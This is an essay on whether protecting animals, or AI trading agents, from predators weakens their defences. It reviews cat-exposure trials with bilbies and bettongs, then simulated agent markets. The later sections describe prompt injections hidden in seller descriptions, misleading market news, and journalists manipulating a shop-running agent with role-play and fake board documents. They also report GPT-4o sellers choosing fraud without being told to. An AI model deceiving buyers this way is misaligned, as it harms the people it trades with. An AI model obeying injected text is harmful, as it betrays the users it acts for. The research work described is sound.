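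Ross and colleagues could not tell whether the bilbies had learned to be warier from encounters with cats, or whether the cats had killed the careless ones before the test began. They found bilby remains in cat droppings and stomachs, so they knew that cats were eating bilbies during the exposure, but they did not know how many the cats had killed.

Those deaths matter for judging the method. Suppose a manager has 100 naive bilbies, and that the survival rates in the experiment are accurate. Releasing all 100 immediately would leave 29 alive after 40 days. If exposure first killed a share *m* of them, the number alive after release would be

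100 × (1 − *m*) × 0.67.

If 30% died during exposure, 47 would survive the release, a clear gain. If 57% died, only 29 would survive, no more than without exposure, so exposure to the cats would only make the deaths happen earlier.

This calculation leaves out births, and the bilbies bred while they lived with cats. Even if exposure saved no animals in the first generation, it could help later generations if the survivors passed on their wariness. But a predator-free population would also breed, probably faster, so a full comparison has to count births and deaths in both populations.

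Ross and colleagues suggest testing behaviour before and after exposure. If individual animals became warier, that would be evidence of learning. If they stayed the same while the population became warier, selection would be the better explanation. Biologists could then raise the young of exposed and naive parents together, away from cats, as they did with the quolls, to see whether the difference is inherited. The distinction matters to managers because learned wariness might be lost when the animals that learned it die, unless they teach their young.

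### Evidence from bettongs

Burrowing bettongs are small, social relatives of kangaroos. Cats and foxes helped wipe them out on the Australian mainland, and they survived only on islands until biologists brought them back to fenced reserves. In late 2014, 353 of them moved into the cat paddock with the bilbies.

After 18 months with cats, these bettongs fled from greater distances and approached food trays more slowly than those in predator-free paddocks, according to Blumstein and colleagues. They also became more cautious around the scent of cats, and were just as cautious around that of Tasmanian devils, which their ancestors had not met for at least 8,000 years. Bettongs that had not lived with cats reacted the same way to every scent. If this result holds up, living with one predator may prepare prey for others.

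The exposed bettongs also had larger hind feet, whether they had been moved into the paddock or born there. Larger feet might help a bettong escape, but foot size did not predict which bettongs survived when they were first put in with the cats. Later work found signs of selection on some physical traits.

The two groups in these comparisons lived in different paddocks, so food, crowding or plant cover might have affected their behaviour. In 2020, biologists therefore moved 11 bettongs from each group into one predator-free paddock of eight hectares. The exposed population had lived with cats for up to six years. Some differences in behaviour remained up to seven months after the move, according to results published in 2024.

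The naive females gave more alarm calls, which are loud enough to help a predator find the caller. At feeding trays scented with cat urine, exposed bettongs raised their heads more often to look around. Naive bettongs, including young born in the paddock, became calmer in traps over the months, while the exposed ones did not. The researchers detected no difference between the groups in their use of warrens, visits to feeding stations or reactions to a stuffed cat.

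Some of the other results are hard to interpret. In an unfamiliar pen, exposed bettongs spent less time under plants than naive ones, the opposite of what the bilbies did. They also started eating sooner at trays that smelled of cat, whereas earlier tests had treated a slow approach as a sign of caution. The researchers suggest that eating quickly reduces the time an animal spends in danger. That may be true, but if both fast and slow feeding count as caution, the test can't show that exposure failed. The samples were also small, with only 11 bettongs coming out of the burrow in the pen test.

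The shared paddock makes differences in surroundings a less likely explanation for the results, but the experiment did not measure survival among predators. Bannister and colleagues reported in 2016 that bettongs with experience of predators fared no better than naive ones after release among predators. The evidence that this kind of long exposure improves survival therefore comes mainly from the 42 bilbies with transmitters.

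### How many predators are enough?

The right number of predators depends on how many prey animals there are and how fast they breed. With too few predators, most animals never face an attack, so they have little to learn from, and careless animals leave nearly as many young as wary ones. With too many, the population collapses before it can adapt.

In *Understanding predator densities for successful co-existence of alien predators and threatened prey*, Moseby, Letnic and colleagues followed the bettongs and bilbies in the cat paddock as the number of cats rose. The paddock held one cat when the prey arrived. Six to eight months later, after the prey had had time to find shelter, the team added five more. Cats later bred in the paddock, and others got in from outside.

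| Date | Cats per square kilometre | Estimated number of bettongs |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | 0.04 | 353 |
| April 2016 | 0.12 | 494 |
| April 2017 | 0.35 | 858 |

Cat density eventually reached 0.46 per square kilometre, and bettongs and bilbies were both still there in September 2018. Bilby tracks increased from about 2.5 to 9.6 per kilometre. Bettongs also increased, but more slowly than in the predator-free paddock, so the cats still had an effect.

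A single fox probably did far more damage than the cats. In an earlier trial in the same paddock, 66 bettongs founded a population that lived with between one and four cats for more than three years. Around the start of 2012, a fox got in through a hole in the fence. Bettong tracks fell from 28.6 per kilometre in December 2011 to 6.0 in February 2012, and by March 2013 there were none. Cat tracks increased over the same period, so cats may have caused some of the deaths. But the later population thrived with many more cats and no fox, so the fox is the most likely cause of the collapse.

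A cat density that is safe in one place may be unsafe in another, because the number of cats a bettong population can withstand depends on how many bettongs there are. Suppose bettongs would increase by 70% a year without predators, and each cat kills 30 a year (both figures are invented). A population of *N* bettongs can then support up to 0.7*N* / 30 cats without shrinking.

| Bettongs | Most cats they can support | Share that one cat kills in a year |
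|---|---|---|
| 66 | 1 | 45% |
| 353 | 8 | 8% |
| 858 | 20 | 3% |

One cat would be almost too many for 66 bettongs, but might have little effect on the behaviour of 858. A fox that killed 100 bettongs a year would wipe out a population of 100 in the third year. Real predators are less regular, and kill fewer bettongs when bettongs are hard to find or rabbits are plentiful. A manager would therefore have to keep counting both predators and prey instead of relying on a fixed number of cats.

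The team mostly added large male cats, because earlier research had found that they killed a disproportionate share of bettong-sized prey. The bettongs might therefore cope with a higher density of ordinary cats. But cats can learn to hunt difficult prey, so a density that is safe at first may not stay safe.

Too many predators can also weaken the selection for wariness that exposure relies on, because even wary animals soon die. Bannister and colleagues found in 2021 that bettongs' individual traits influenced their survival only when there were few predators. The claim that too few predators have little effect is reasonable but rests mostly on theory. Researchers could test it by keeping similar prey populations with different numbers of cats, then releasing the prey in the same place.

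### Larger trials

By 2026, conservationists were also using controlled exposure in Sturt National Park, in far north-west New South Wales. In the park's Wild Training Zone, native mammals live alongside cats, and managers keep the number of cats at about 10% of that outside.

We can't tell from that percentage alone how much danger the animals face. If the density outside matched the arid-zone average of 0.18 cats per square kilometre, the density inside would be about 0.02, half the lowest density in the bilby experiment. But estimates for arid sites run as high as 2.4, and 10% of that would be 0.24, enough for many encounters. To compare the zone with Arid Recovery, we would need managers to report actual densities and how many animals die and breed.

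Conservationists have released woylies outside the fence of a haven at Mt Gibson in Western Australia. A release like this can show whether haven animals can survive without a fence. Testing whether earlier exposure to predators helps would require releasing some woylies that have lived with predators and some that have not.

### Can managers stop controlling predators?

Living with a few real predators probably doesn't prepare animals better. In *Investigating the Causes of an Extinction Catastrophe*, Woinarski, Legge and colleagues (2026) argue that controlling cats and foxes remains essential for Australia's mammals. They were responding to a 2025 article by Wallach and Lundgren, who found no compelling evidence that these predators were primary causes of the country's mammal extinctions. Wallach and Lundgren pointed out, among other things, that many native mammals were last recorded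 in a region before cats or foxes arrived there.

Woinarski and colleagues reply that the last record of a species in a remote desert is a poor guide to when it died out. They reanalysed the same records and found that native mammals had disappeared an average of 41 years after cats arrived. The timing is consistent with cats being to blame but doesn't prove it, because farming, grazing and changes in the use of fire were spreading in the same period.

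Reintroductions provide stronger evidence, because managers can remove the predators and see what happens. Releases of vulnerable mammals have almost always failed without enough control of cats and foxes. Burrowing bettongs have returned to the mainland only inside fenced areas with no foxes and very few or no cats. When foxes broke into some reserves, they killed 36% to 77% of the bettongs, even where there were 700 times as many rabbits to eat.

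The case for exposing prey to predators starts from the limits of predator control. Australia's havens cover 3,761 square kilometres in total, while burrowing bettongs alone once lived across more than a million. No one currently knows how to remove cats from the whole mainland. Moseby and colleagues also argue that poisoning and trapping may leave behind the predators best at avoiding them, and that control may stop when funding runs out. If exposure lets prey live with more cats than before, control doesn't have to be perfect.

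Most of this disagreement is about emphasis. Katherine Moseby and Mike Letnic, who helped propose controlled exposure, also co-wrote the 2026 paper, which calls for native species to have opportunities to adapt to cats and foxes. The 2015 proposal never recommended giving up predator control. The dispute with Wallach and Lundgren is much deeper, because it concerns whether cats and foxes are the main problem.

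The results so far support using both methods. A third of the exposed bilbies with known fates died within 40 days, so experience did not make cats harmless. The paddock trials suggest that managers may be able to tolerate some cats around bettongs but must keep foxes out. Moseby and colleagues suggest that cheaper fences, which deter cats without stopping every one, might be enough in some places. Controlling only foxes may not be enough, however, because cats can do serious damage to bettongs and other native mammals once foxes are scarce.

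## Could a protected market weaken an AI agent's defences in the same way?

Captive-bred parrots never learned to escape hawks, whereas the island quolls probably lost their fear of dingoes because bold quolls outcompeted wary ones. An AI agent could lack defences for similar reasons. It might never meet a hostile trader during training, or developers and customers might keep choosing versions that check less. There is evidence for part of the first possibility, though not yet from trading, and the second is mostly conjecture.

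### Training without hostile traders

Developers often train agents on simulated conversations, because practice with real people is slow and expensive. Another language model usually plays the customer, and it tends to be too helpful. *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation* (2026) calls this "benevolence bias".

*MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) measured how much easier helpful customers make an agent's job. The agent, built on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, attempted a standard set of customer-service tasks. It succeeded with 63.6% of real users and with 82.4% to 84.4% of users simulated by leading commercial models. Testing with simulated users therefore missed more than half of the agent's failures.

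The team then built a simulator that acts more like real people, with 13 awkward behaviours such as changing its requirements midway or refusing to answer a clarifying question. Agents that practised with this simulator did better than agents that practised with GPT-5.5, and the advantage held with all nine simulated users that the team kept out of training. This is close to an experiment on missed learning, because the agents differed mainly in whom they had practised with.

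But a customer who keeps changing her mind still wants the agent to succeed, while a hostile trader profits when it fails. *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents* (Shim and colleagues, 2025) also found that agents did worse with uncooperative customers, but those customers still supplied all the information the agent needed. So there is good evidence that practice partners are often too easy, and some evidence that this leaves agents worse at dealing with difficult people. Easy practice plausibly leaves them worse at dealing with swindlers too, but these studies did not test that.

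### Keeping the agents that close deals

Selection can remove caution only if versions of an agent differ in how careful they are and people choose between them using a measure on which more careful versions score worse. Jolly and Phillips proposed the same trade-off for the quolls.

Caution could worsen an agent's results on deals closed, speed and refusal rate. In the simulated market that Bansal and colleagues built, buyers' agents so strongly preferred the first proposal they received that speed gave sellers a 10- to 30-fold advantage over quality. A seller's agent that paused to check a buyer would lose many sales there.

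The nearest evidence from real training is in *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning* (Hahm, Min and colleagues, 2025). Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a narrower set of examples. Fine-tuning models to carry out tasks as agents unintentionally made them more likely to perform harmful tasks and less likely to refuse them.

That result concerns harmful requests from users rather than bad offers from traders, and it shows the effect of training one model, not of choosing between several. There seems to be no published evidence that customers choose agents by how many deals they close, or that developers have removed fraud checks to raise that number. Both are reasonable guesses about how a competitive business would behave.

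### When does a check pay?

A simple model shows when an owner would be better off without a check. Suppose a check costs *c* per trade, including any honest deals it loses. A hostile trader attacks with probability *p*, and each attack costs an unprotected agent's owner *L*. The market refunds a share *r* of the loss. If the check stops every attack, it pays for the owner only when

(1 − *r*)*pL* > *c*.

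Without refunds, this is the same condition under which wariness spreads in the quoll model. Havens make wariness a burden by lowering *p*. Refunds can make an agent's checks a burden even if attacks are just as common, because the owner bears less of each loss.

Take some invented numbers, with attacks on 1% of trades, a loss of $200 per attack and a check that costs $0.50.

| Share of loss refunded | Owner's average loss per trade without the check | Owner's gain per trade from checking |
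|---|---|---|
| 0% | $2.00 | $1.50 |
| 50% | $1.00 | $0.50 |
| 75% | $0.50 | $0 |
| 90% | $0.20 | −$0.30 |
| 100% | $0 | −$0.50 |

The check breaks even at a refund of 75%, and above that it costs more than it saves. If it catches only half of the attacks, the break-even refund falls to 50%. Keeping hostile traders out has a similar effect. Even without refunds, a perfect check costs more than it saves once attacks fall below one trade in 400.

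Suppose the owner drops the check in a market that refunds 90%, then moves the agent to one with attacks on 5% of trades and no refunds. The agent loses an average of $10 per trade there, while the check would cost $0.50. Dropping the check saved $0.30 per trade in the protected market, so about 32 trades in the new market would wipe out the savings from 1,000 protected trades.

Inside the protected market, leaving out the check saves the owner $0.50 per trade and causes $2.00 in losses. Whoever funds the refunds pays $1.80 of those losses, so the decision makes sense for the owner but not for the market as a whole. Economists call this moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else bears the cost.

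It matters who compensates a cheated buyer. In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) simulated a market in which sellers could back their claims with a deposit. A buyer who paid for a good product and got a poor one lost $4, but could spend $1 on a challenge and collect the seller's $8 deposit. The buyer therefore came out $3 ahead, equivalent to a refund of 175% of its loss. Because the money came from dishonest sellers, cheating also became rarer. With generous compensation and less cheating, a buyer has little reason to study sellers beyond checking for a deposit, and that habit would be useless in a market without deposits.

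A developer could also drop a useful check by mistake. If 1% of trades are attacked and there are no refunds, a trial of 100 trades has a 37% chance of containing no attack. In that case, the version without the check would look $50 cheaper. A developer who releases whichever version scores better could then remove the agent's defence in one decision, whereas the quolls lost theirs over 13 generations.

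### Naïve agents and inconsistent agents

Checking whether a trader is honest helps a naïve agent, one that misjudges the trader or the goods. It doesn't help an agent with inconsistent preferences, which can lose money through trades it fully understands. In a money pump, the trader tells no lies, and the agent pays for each swap because it prefers what it is getting.

In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) simulated markets for services such as repairs, where the seller knows better than the buyer what work is necessary. The buyers were clearly naive. Over repeated rounds, they judged sellers mostly by price, and sellers often cheated them and were penalised too little for it.

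An agent can also be consistent but badly wrong. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) gives the example of a forecaster who is certain that every share price will rise by exactly 150%. This forecast doesn't contradict itself, so no set of bets against it is guaranteed to profit.

Several experiments have looked for inconsistencies that a trader could exploit. *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment* (2024), an early example, searches a model's choices for circular preferences and then asks the model whether it wants to remove them. It focuses on circular preferences because they make money pumps easy to build.

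Such circles seem to be rare, at least in choices between investments. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, asked 12 models to choose between portfolios with different returns and risks. On a scale where 1 means no circles, the models scored between 0.857 and 1. But adding a third portfolio that was plainly worse than one of the others changed how strongly the models preferred one of the original two, though it would reverse a choice only when those two were nearly tied.

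Two features of the experiment limit how far its results apply to trading agents. The models had to answer with a single letter, without reasoning first. The researchers also showed each pair in both orders and cancelled out the effect of position, whereas a hostile trader can choose whichever order works best.

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) reports significant inconsistency in every model and dataset it tested, which random noise could not explain. This and the finding that circles are rare can both be true, because the paper uses a stricter standard. If a model picks A over B 80% of the time and B over C 80% of the time, it must pick A over C at least 80% of the time to pass. A model that picks A over C only 60% of the time fails, but its preferences don't form a circle, because it still picks A over C more often than not. The three-swap money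 pump works only if a model usually picks C over A. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that the results of such tests depend on the prompt, the model, its version and the subject.

A hostile trader could also exploit inconsistencies in the probabilities that models state. Andrews and Sarkar asked 15 models how likely a share's return was to fall in various ranges, then calculated the largest profit a bettor could guarantee through a Dutch book, a set of bets at those odds that makes money whatever happens. In one case, a model gave a 40% chance of a small fall, a 38.33% chance of a small rise and an 81.67% chance of one or the other, although the first two add up to only 78.33%. If each bet paid $1, a bettor could buy the two separate bets for 78.33 cents, sell the combined bet for 81.67 cents and keep about 3.3 cents whatever the share did.

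The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.2 cents per dollar staked for the most consistent model to 19.9 cents for the least. Even a remark that the user's phone battery was at 70% made the most closely studied model's answers less consistent. Asking all 14 questions together almost eliminated the inconsistency, but a hostile trader would presumably ask each one in a separate conversation.

These profits measure how inconsistent the agents' odds are. Nobody placed the bets, and an agent that states careless odds might still refuse to trade at them. The experiments show inconsistencies that a trader might exploit, but no trader took money from an agent this way in any of them.

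An agent can also be inconsistent before it enters a market. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) proves that a model that learned to predict its training text perfectly could still give different odds for the same claim. Suppose people tend to assert the claim in one language and deny it in another. The model might then give the claim a 60% chance in the first language and a 40% chance in the second. A trader could buy at 40 cents in one conversation, sell at 60 cents in the other and make 20 cents whether or not the claim is true.

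As with the money pump, refunds leave less reason to fix a flaw like this. The refund condition applies unchanged if *L* is what a hostile trader can extract and *c* is the cost of making the agent consistent, spread over its trades. Biology offers much weaker support here, because predators kill animals that misjudge danger or can't escape it, and nothing in the release studies resembles a money pump. The studies are therefore mainly evidence about naïveté.

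Researchers could distinguish the two weaknesses by giving an agent complete and accurate information about every trader and product. If the agent then stopped losing money, the problem was probably naïveté, but if it kept accepting trades that left it worse off, inconsistency or poor arithmetic would be more likely.

### What should happen if the comparison holds?

The comparison makes four predictions about agents that leave a protected market:

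1. Their losses will be concentrated soon after the move.
2. Their scores inside the protected market will give no warning.
3. Agents from markets with more generous refunds will do worse.
4. Agents that had already met some fraud will do better.

To test any of these possibilities, researchers would have to move agents from a protected market and otherwise identical agents from an unprotected one into the new market at the same time, because unfamiliar prices and customs could cost any newcomer money.

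Researchers could run a first test in the market that Lei and colleagues simulated, because its buyers remember earlier rounds. They could withdraw the deposits halfway through and see whether those buyers then fare worse than buyers who never had deposits. The same model plays every buyer throughout, so this would test for missed learning but not for selection.

Early losses are likely because hostile traders would find the agent quickly. If they attack 5% of trades, half of all agents will have met one within 14 trades, compared with 69 at the old rate of 1%. Losses will fall afterwards only if something changes, for example if the agent remembers being cheated, its developer retrains it, or its owner withdraws it. An agent with no memory and an inattentive owner would go on losing $10 per trade. Steady losses would therefore count against the timing in the first prediction, but protection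 could still have done harm.

The second prediction holds for the scores that owners and developers usually see. With 90% refunds, a careless agent, which makes no checks, earns more than a careful one, so its score is misleading. But in the model, the careless agent claims a refund on 1% of its trades and the careful one never does, so an operator who counted refunds for each agent would notice the difference.

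An agent's purchase records might reveal inconsistent choices. *Revealed preference with optimal transport* (2024) describes a shopper who buys one basket of goods when a second costs $1 less, then buys the second when the first costs $1 less. A middleman could have made $2 by buying the cheaper basket each time and swapping it for the one the shopper wanted. An operator could search for this pattern before a hostile trader did, although a shopper whose needs had changed would show the same pattern.

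Under the refund model, a single agent should keep checking as before until refunds reach the break-even point, then suddenly stop. Across many agents with different costs, checking would decline gradually as refunds rose. If agents did equally badly after leaving markets with no refunds, half refunds and full refunds, the refund model would be wrong, though a lack of practice with hostile traders could still be harmful.

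Some evidence suggests that exposure to fraud strengthens an agent's defences. In *Agent Bazaar*, Karten, Crow and Jin (2026) trained a buyer's agent in a simulated used-car market, raising the number of fraudulent sellers from three in 12 to about seven as the agent improved. The agent's detection rate rose from 88% before training to 92% afterwards. The improvement is small, and they did not train a second agent without fraud for comparison. They also did not test the trained agent against opponents that keep adapting.

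Karten and colleagues directly rewarded the agent for detecting fraud, which made up 40% of its training score. An ordinary market offers no such reward, and one with full refunds also removes the penalty for missing fraud. With refunds, an agent might meet fraud every day and learn only that it does no harm, like the caged parrots whose wire stopped every hawk. A better test would compare three groups of agents: those that have never met fraud, those that have met it but always got their money back, and those that have had to bear their losses. If the refunded agents did as well in a hostile market as those that had borne their losses, exposure alone would be enough, and refunds would be much less dangerous than they appear in the model.

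## How do AI agents fare against hostile traders?

AI agents still lose money to hostile traders, although the better models now recognize the crudest tricks. Most of the evidence comes from five simulated markets that researchers described between October 2025 and October 2026. There is also one real case, a small shop that an AI model ran in two offices. Developers replace their models within months, so each result holds only for the models tested, as of the test date.

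### False claims in sellers' descriptions

In October 2025, Bansal and colleagues tested whether businesses in a simulated market could win customers by putting manipulative text in their descriptions. Buyers' AI agents searched the market for restaurants and contractors. The paper's six strategies included an honest description for comparison. Three others were familiar sales tricks: invented credentials, invented reviews and scare stories about competitors. The last two were prompt injections, text disguised as system instructions and meant to make the agent obey.

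The researchers counted how many payments, out of a possible three, went to the manipulating business on average.

| Buyer's model | Payments after sales tricks | Payments after prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Almost no effect | Almost no effect |
| GPT-4.1 | Usually under 1 | Usually under 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Usually under 1 | 1.6 in the worst case |
| GPT-4o | Higher than with honest text | Often all payments |
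| GPT-OSS-20B | Higher, especially after invented credentials and reviews | Often all payments |
| Qwen3-4B | Higher, especially after invented credentials and reviews | Often all payments |

Small size doesn't explain every failure, because GPT-4o also failed and had been OpenAI's leading model in 2024. Qwen3-14B paid the manipulators very little, but only because it rarely completed any payment, so its low losses aren't evidence of caution.

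Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted the lies but, like the other buyers, favored whichever proposal came first. In some tests it accepted the first one every time, so a seller could still have sold it a poor deal by replying quickly.

A year later, stronger buyers did much worse against sellers that nobody had told to cheat. In *Toolflation*, Tang, Bai and colleagues (2026) built a market from real software tools that fetch data from Amazon or Instagram. Ten tools competed on each platform, and the researchers first ran every tool to see which questions it could answer. The buyers, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, saw only a short description of each tool. The sellers' agents could rewrite these descriptions in each of 19 rounds and were told only to get chosen more often.

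The buyers picked a suitable tool for about 89% of the Amazon questions when they saw the vendors' original descriptions. When Gemini 3.8 Flash rewrote the descriptions, this fell to about 30%, barely above the 28% expected from random choice. On the Instagram questions, it fell from 77% to 40%, compared with 35% for random choice. Four other models also exaggerated as sellers, but far less, and the buyers' accuracy never ended more than seven percentage points below its starting level.

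Gullibility was only part of the buyers' problem. The Gemini sellers copied one another until their descriptions were nearly identical, and the buyers then chose the first tool listed for 61–79% of the questions. They couldn't inspect a tool, look up its record or remember earlier purchases, so even a very suspicious buyer would have had little information to judge by. Wariness is likewise of little help to prey when the predator is the better hunter.

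The sellers' behaviour also depended on small details of their instructions. In a shorter trial, the researchers added one sentence asking sellers to claim only what their tools returned, and the Gemini sellers then exaggerated only mildly. This helps buyers only if the seller's owner includes the sentence.

### Misleading market news

Sellers' agents can be victims too. *Market Signal Injection* (Lee and Park, 2026) simulated markets in which two or three firms each let a language model set their prices for 300 rounds. One firm could change how market information appeared to a rival's agent by reformatting the numbers, reordering the entries or adding a vague sentence about market conditions, but it could not give that agent instructions.

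A sentence suggesting that demand was weakening did some of the worst damage. Demand in the simulation never changed, so the sentence contained no real information. Lee and Park measured the effect on an index where 0 is the profit firms earn under normal competition and 1 is the profit they would earn by jointly charging a monopoly price. Under the simulation's demand formula, those profits are about 22 and 34 cents per potential customer per round. The table converts four of the results for two-firm markets into money in the same way.

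| Pricing model | Average profit per firm, no attack | Average profit per firm, with the pessimistic sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31 cents | 18 cents |
| GPT-4o | 29 cents | 1 cent |
| GPT-4o-mini | 29 cents | 0 cents |
| Gemma 2 9B | 21 cents | −22 cents |

The Gemma agents were selling below cost. The researchers did not see this effect when they inserted neutral sentences in the same place; none of the nine comparisons showed a statistically significant change.

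Larger models were not reliably safer. Among the Qwen models, the damage almost doubled from 7 billion to 14 billion parameters, then fell at 32 and 72 billion. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model did worse than all four.

The experiment shows that a hostile trader can cause large losses, but not that it can profit from them. In the two-firm markets, the other firm's price moved 83–99% as much as the target's, so the attacker probably lost a good deal of its own profit. It could gain in the long run if its rival went out of business, but the simulation did not let firms leave the market.

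Lee and Park also tried deleting the added commentary before the agent could read it. This raised average profit in the GPT-4o market from 1 cent to about 23 cents, still below the original 29. Like the fence around a haven, the filter kept the danger out but left the agent as easily misled as before. Outside the simulation, a warning of falling demand may be true, and an agent that never sees it will set the wrong price.

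### When ordinary agents become the hostile traders

An AI agent can be a hostile trader without working for a criminal. In May 2026, Lei and colleagues described a market in which GPT-4o played ten sellers and ten buyers for ten rounds. A seller earned $4 by honestly selling a high-quality product and $6 by passing off a low-quality product as high-quality. Sellers were instructed to maximise profit and told they could advertise any quality they liked, but they were not told to cheat.

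The researchers reported high rates of "manipulation intent", the share of exploitative answers that sellers gave in interviews. In every round, the researchers described a situation to each seller and offered an exploitative answer and an honest one. The sellers did not remember the interviews afterwards.

| Situation described to the seller | Exploitative answers |
|---|---|
| The market closes after this round | 100% |
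| Past fraud has led to bad reviews, and a new identity would erase them | 63.4% |
| The market has just opened and buyers know nothing about the seller | 43.4% |
| Cutting prices would build a good reputation quickly | 23.2% |
| Ratings appear only after a delay | 16.2% |

The 63.4% figure measures how often sellers accepted the idea of a new identity, not how often they would have thought of it themselves. The question had them suppose they had committed fraud and then suggested the new identity. The question about cutting prices is a poor test of dishonesty, since honest shops cut prices too.

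The sellers' behavior in the market is better evidence. The market let them take new identities, which they did about 11 times per run, and 26% of the units they listed were low-quality products advertised as high-quality. The new identities gained them nothing, however, because a bad reputation didn't reduce a seller's sales. The buyers had more than enough money to buy everything on sale, and they did so whatever the seller's rating.

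Lei and colleagues then compared this market with one where sellers could back their claims with a deposit. In these runs, fraudulent products made up 13% of sales without deposits and 3% with them. The buyers' total benefit (the value of what they received minus what they paid) rose from $776 to $1,485. About five sixths of that gain came from sellers offering more genuine high-quality products, and most of the rest came from less fraud.

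Deposits seem to have worked only by deterring fraud. The reported totals match a market in which no buyer collected a deposit, so the few buyers who were still cheated apparently bore the loss themselves. Deposits made little difference when the researchers told sellers that a price war had begun. Fraudulent sales then averaged 9.8 per run without deposits and 8.0 with them.

The team did not repeat the interviews in the market with deposits, so we don't know whether the sellers there had become less willing to cheat or were only waiting for a better opportunity.

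### What a platform's checks can miss

*BazaarBench* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, October 2026) looks more closely at what happens when a platform's checks are weak. It simulates second-hand markets, each with 100 agents that buy and sell for their users. Each market ran for 30 simulated days. The researchers then copied it and put the model they were testing in charge of 20 of the agents for another seven days.

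Five models were tested under three sets of instructions. Under the ordinary instructions, agents were to list only what they owned, describe it truthfully and keep personal information private. A second version added deadlines for buying and selling. Under the adversarial version, the 20 agents were to get money out of other traders, for example by listing goods they didn't have.

The platform had full records of each item's owner and condition, but it used them mainly to document failures. During the first 30 days it blocked listings whose titles didn't match the seller's inventory, but 292 of 318 listings for goods the seller didn't own still reached other traders. In the seven-day runs it recorded mismatches without blocking the listings. The platform also didn't reserve an item once a seller accepted an offer, so the seller could promise it to someone else. Buyers could inspect goods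 at a meeting, but not goods that came by post. A sale counted as complete once both sides confirmed it.

The next table gives the share of sellers' agreed deals that went through on the platform even though the item was unavailable or in worse condition than claimed.

| Seller's model | Ordinary instructions | Adversarial instructions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 13.1% | 16.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 13.9% | 55.5% |
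| GPT-5.4-mini | 15.2% | 16.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 17.5% | 31.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 19.7% | 41.4% |
| All five | 15.4% | 33.4% |

All five models sometimes promised one item to several buyers under ordinary instructions, so a buyer could lose money without meeting anyone who meant to cheat. Deadlines increased the number of attempts to do this from 71 to 107, and the share of completed purchases affected by a seller's false claim or double promise from 14% to 19%.

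The jump under adversarial instructions mostly measures how readily a model obeys an order to cheat, and is weaker evidence of how well the other agents defended themselves. Completion rates give some idea of those defenses. The platform recorded 86% of deals as completed under ordinary instructions and 83% under adversarial ones, so traders kept confirming deals at almost the same rate when a fifth of the agents around them had orders to exploit them.

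Cheating also raised average weekly earnings per tested agent, from $20 under ordinary instructions to $33 under adversarial ones. Most of the increase came from sales of goods that the sellers had never held. Wang and colleagues recalculated earnings assuming that an inspection always reveals a problem and that the buyer then refuses the item. Earnings were then $17.65 under ordinary instructions and $18.18 under adversarial ones, so reliable inspection would have cut the gain from cheating from about $13 a week to about 50 cents.

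That is good news for a platform that can make inspections work, although honest agents there would get little practice in spotting cheats.

### One shop, two groups of customers

In spring 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The agent chose the stock, set the prices and answered customers through the office's messaging service.

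Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes an AI agent that ran a shop whose customers were mostly Anthropic employees. They haggled and joked with the agent, and talked it into giving out discount codes and some free goods. It also sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them. When a customer pointed out that nearly everyone who shopped there qualified for the staff discount, the agent announced that it would end the discounts, but offered them again within days. It refused when some employees tried to get dangerous items or information from it. The shop's net worth fell from about $1,000 to just under $800.

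Later that year, the Wall Street Journal hosted a version of the shop in its newsroom, where the customers were much more hostile, as Joanna Stern (2025) describes in *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine*. One reporter spent more than 140 messages persuading the agent that it was a Soviet vending machine, and it began giving its goods away. Another cited an invented company rule to make it stop charging. After Anthropic added a second agent as a supervisor, journalists produced fake board documents to strip the supervisor of its authority. The shop gave away nearly all its stock, including a PlayStation 5, and ended up more than $1,000 in the red.

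Losses were about five times as large at the office where customers attacked harder, but the attacks may not fully explain the difference. The two trials also differed in their equipment, stock and length, and Anthropic had revised the system in between. The journalists were also testing the agent for a story. Few real customers would send 140 messages for a free snack, though a thief might if one successful approach worked on thousands of shops.

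The first office wasn't a protected market either. Its customers were friendlier, but they still took money from the shop, and nobody gave it back. Claude was already too willing to grant requests when it arrived, and Anthropic suspected that this came from training it as a helpful assistant.

### Did protection cause the weakness?

No published study seems to have exposed matched agents, some developed with market protection and some without, to the same hostile traders. The experiments therefore show that agents are vulnerable, but not that protection caused this vulnerability.

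Most of these agents had no known history in a protected market. Bansal and colleagues used general-purpose models as buyers and did not train them in any market beforehand, so the models' weaknesses must have come from somewhere else. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 responded very differently to the same lies in the same market, which suggests that differences in how their developers built them mattered. The buyers in the tool market also had no way to check sellers' claims, and different training would not have given them one.

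The results fit better with agents never having learned certain defences than with agents having lost them. No experiment showed an agent becoming less cautious after trading under protection. But the first explanation is also untested, because testing it requires a comparison group that had the chance to learn those defences.

Tang and colleagues ran something close to part of the necessary test. They observed the same buyers before and after sellers began to exaggerate, much as a biologist might watch a population when a new predator arrives. The fall from 89% to 30% shows how dangerous the exaggeration was. But every buyer had the same past, so the experiment can't show whether a different past would have helped.

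Researchers could create the missing group using the copied markets that Wang and colleagues built. They could run the first 30 days twice, once with full refunds and once without, and then introduce the same cheats into both markets. If the agents from the market with refunds lost more, their earlier protection would be the likely reason. This would test only the effect of what agents remember, because 30 days of trading adds to an agent's history but doesn't change the underlying model. Researchers would need separately trained copies of the model to find out whether protection affects what it learns in training.

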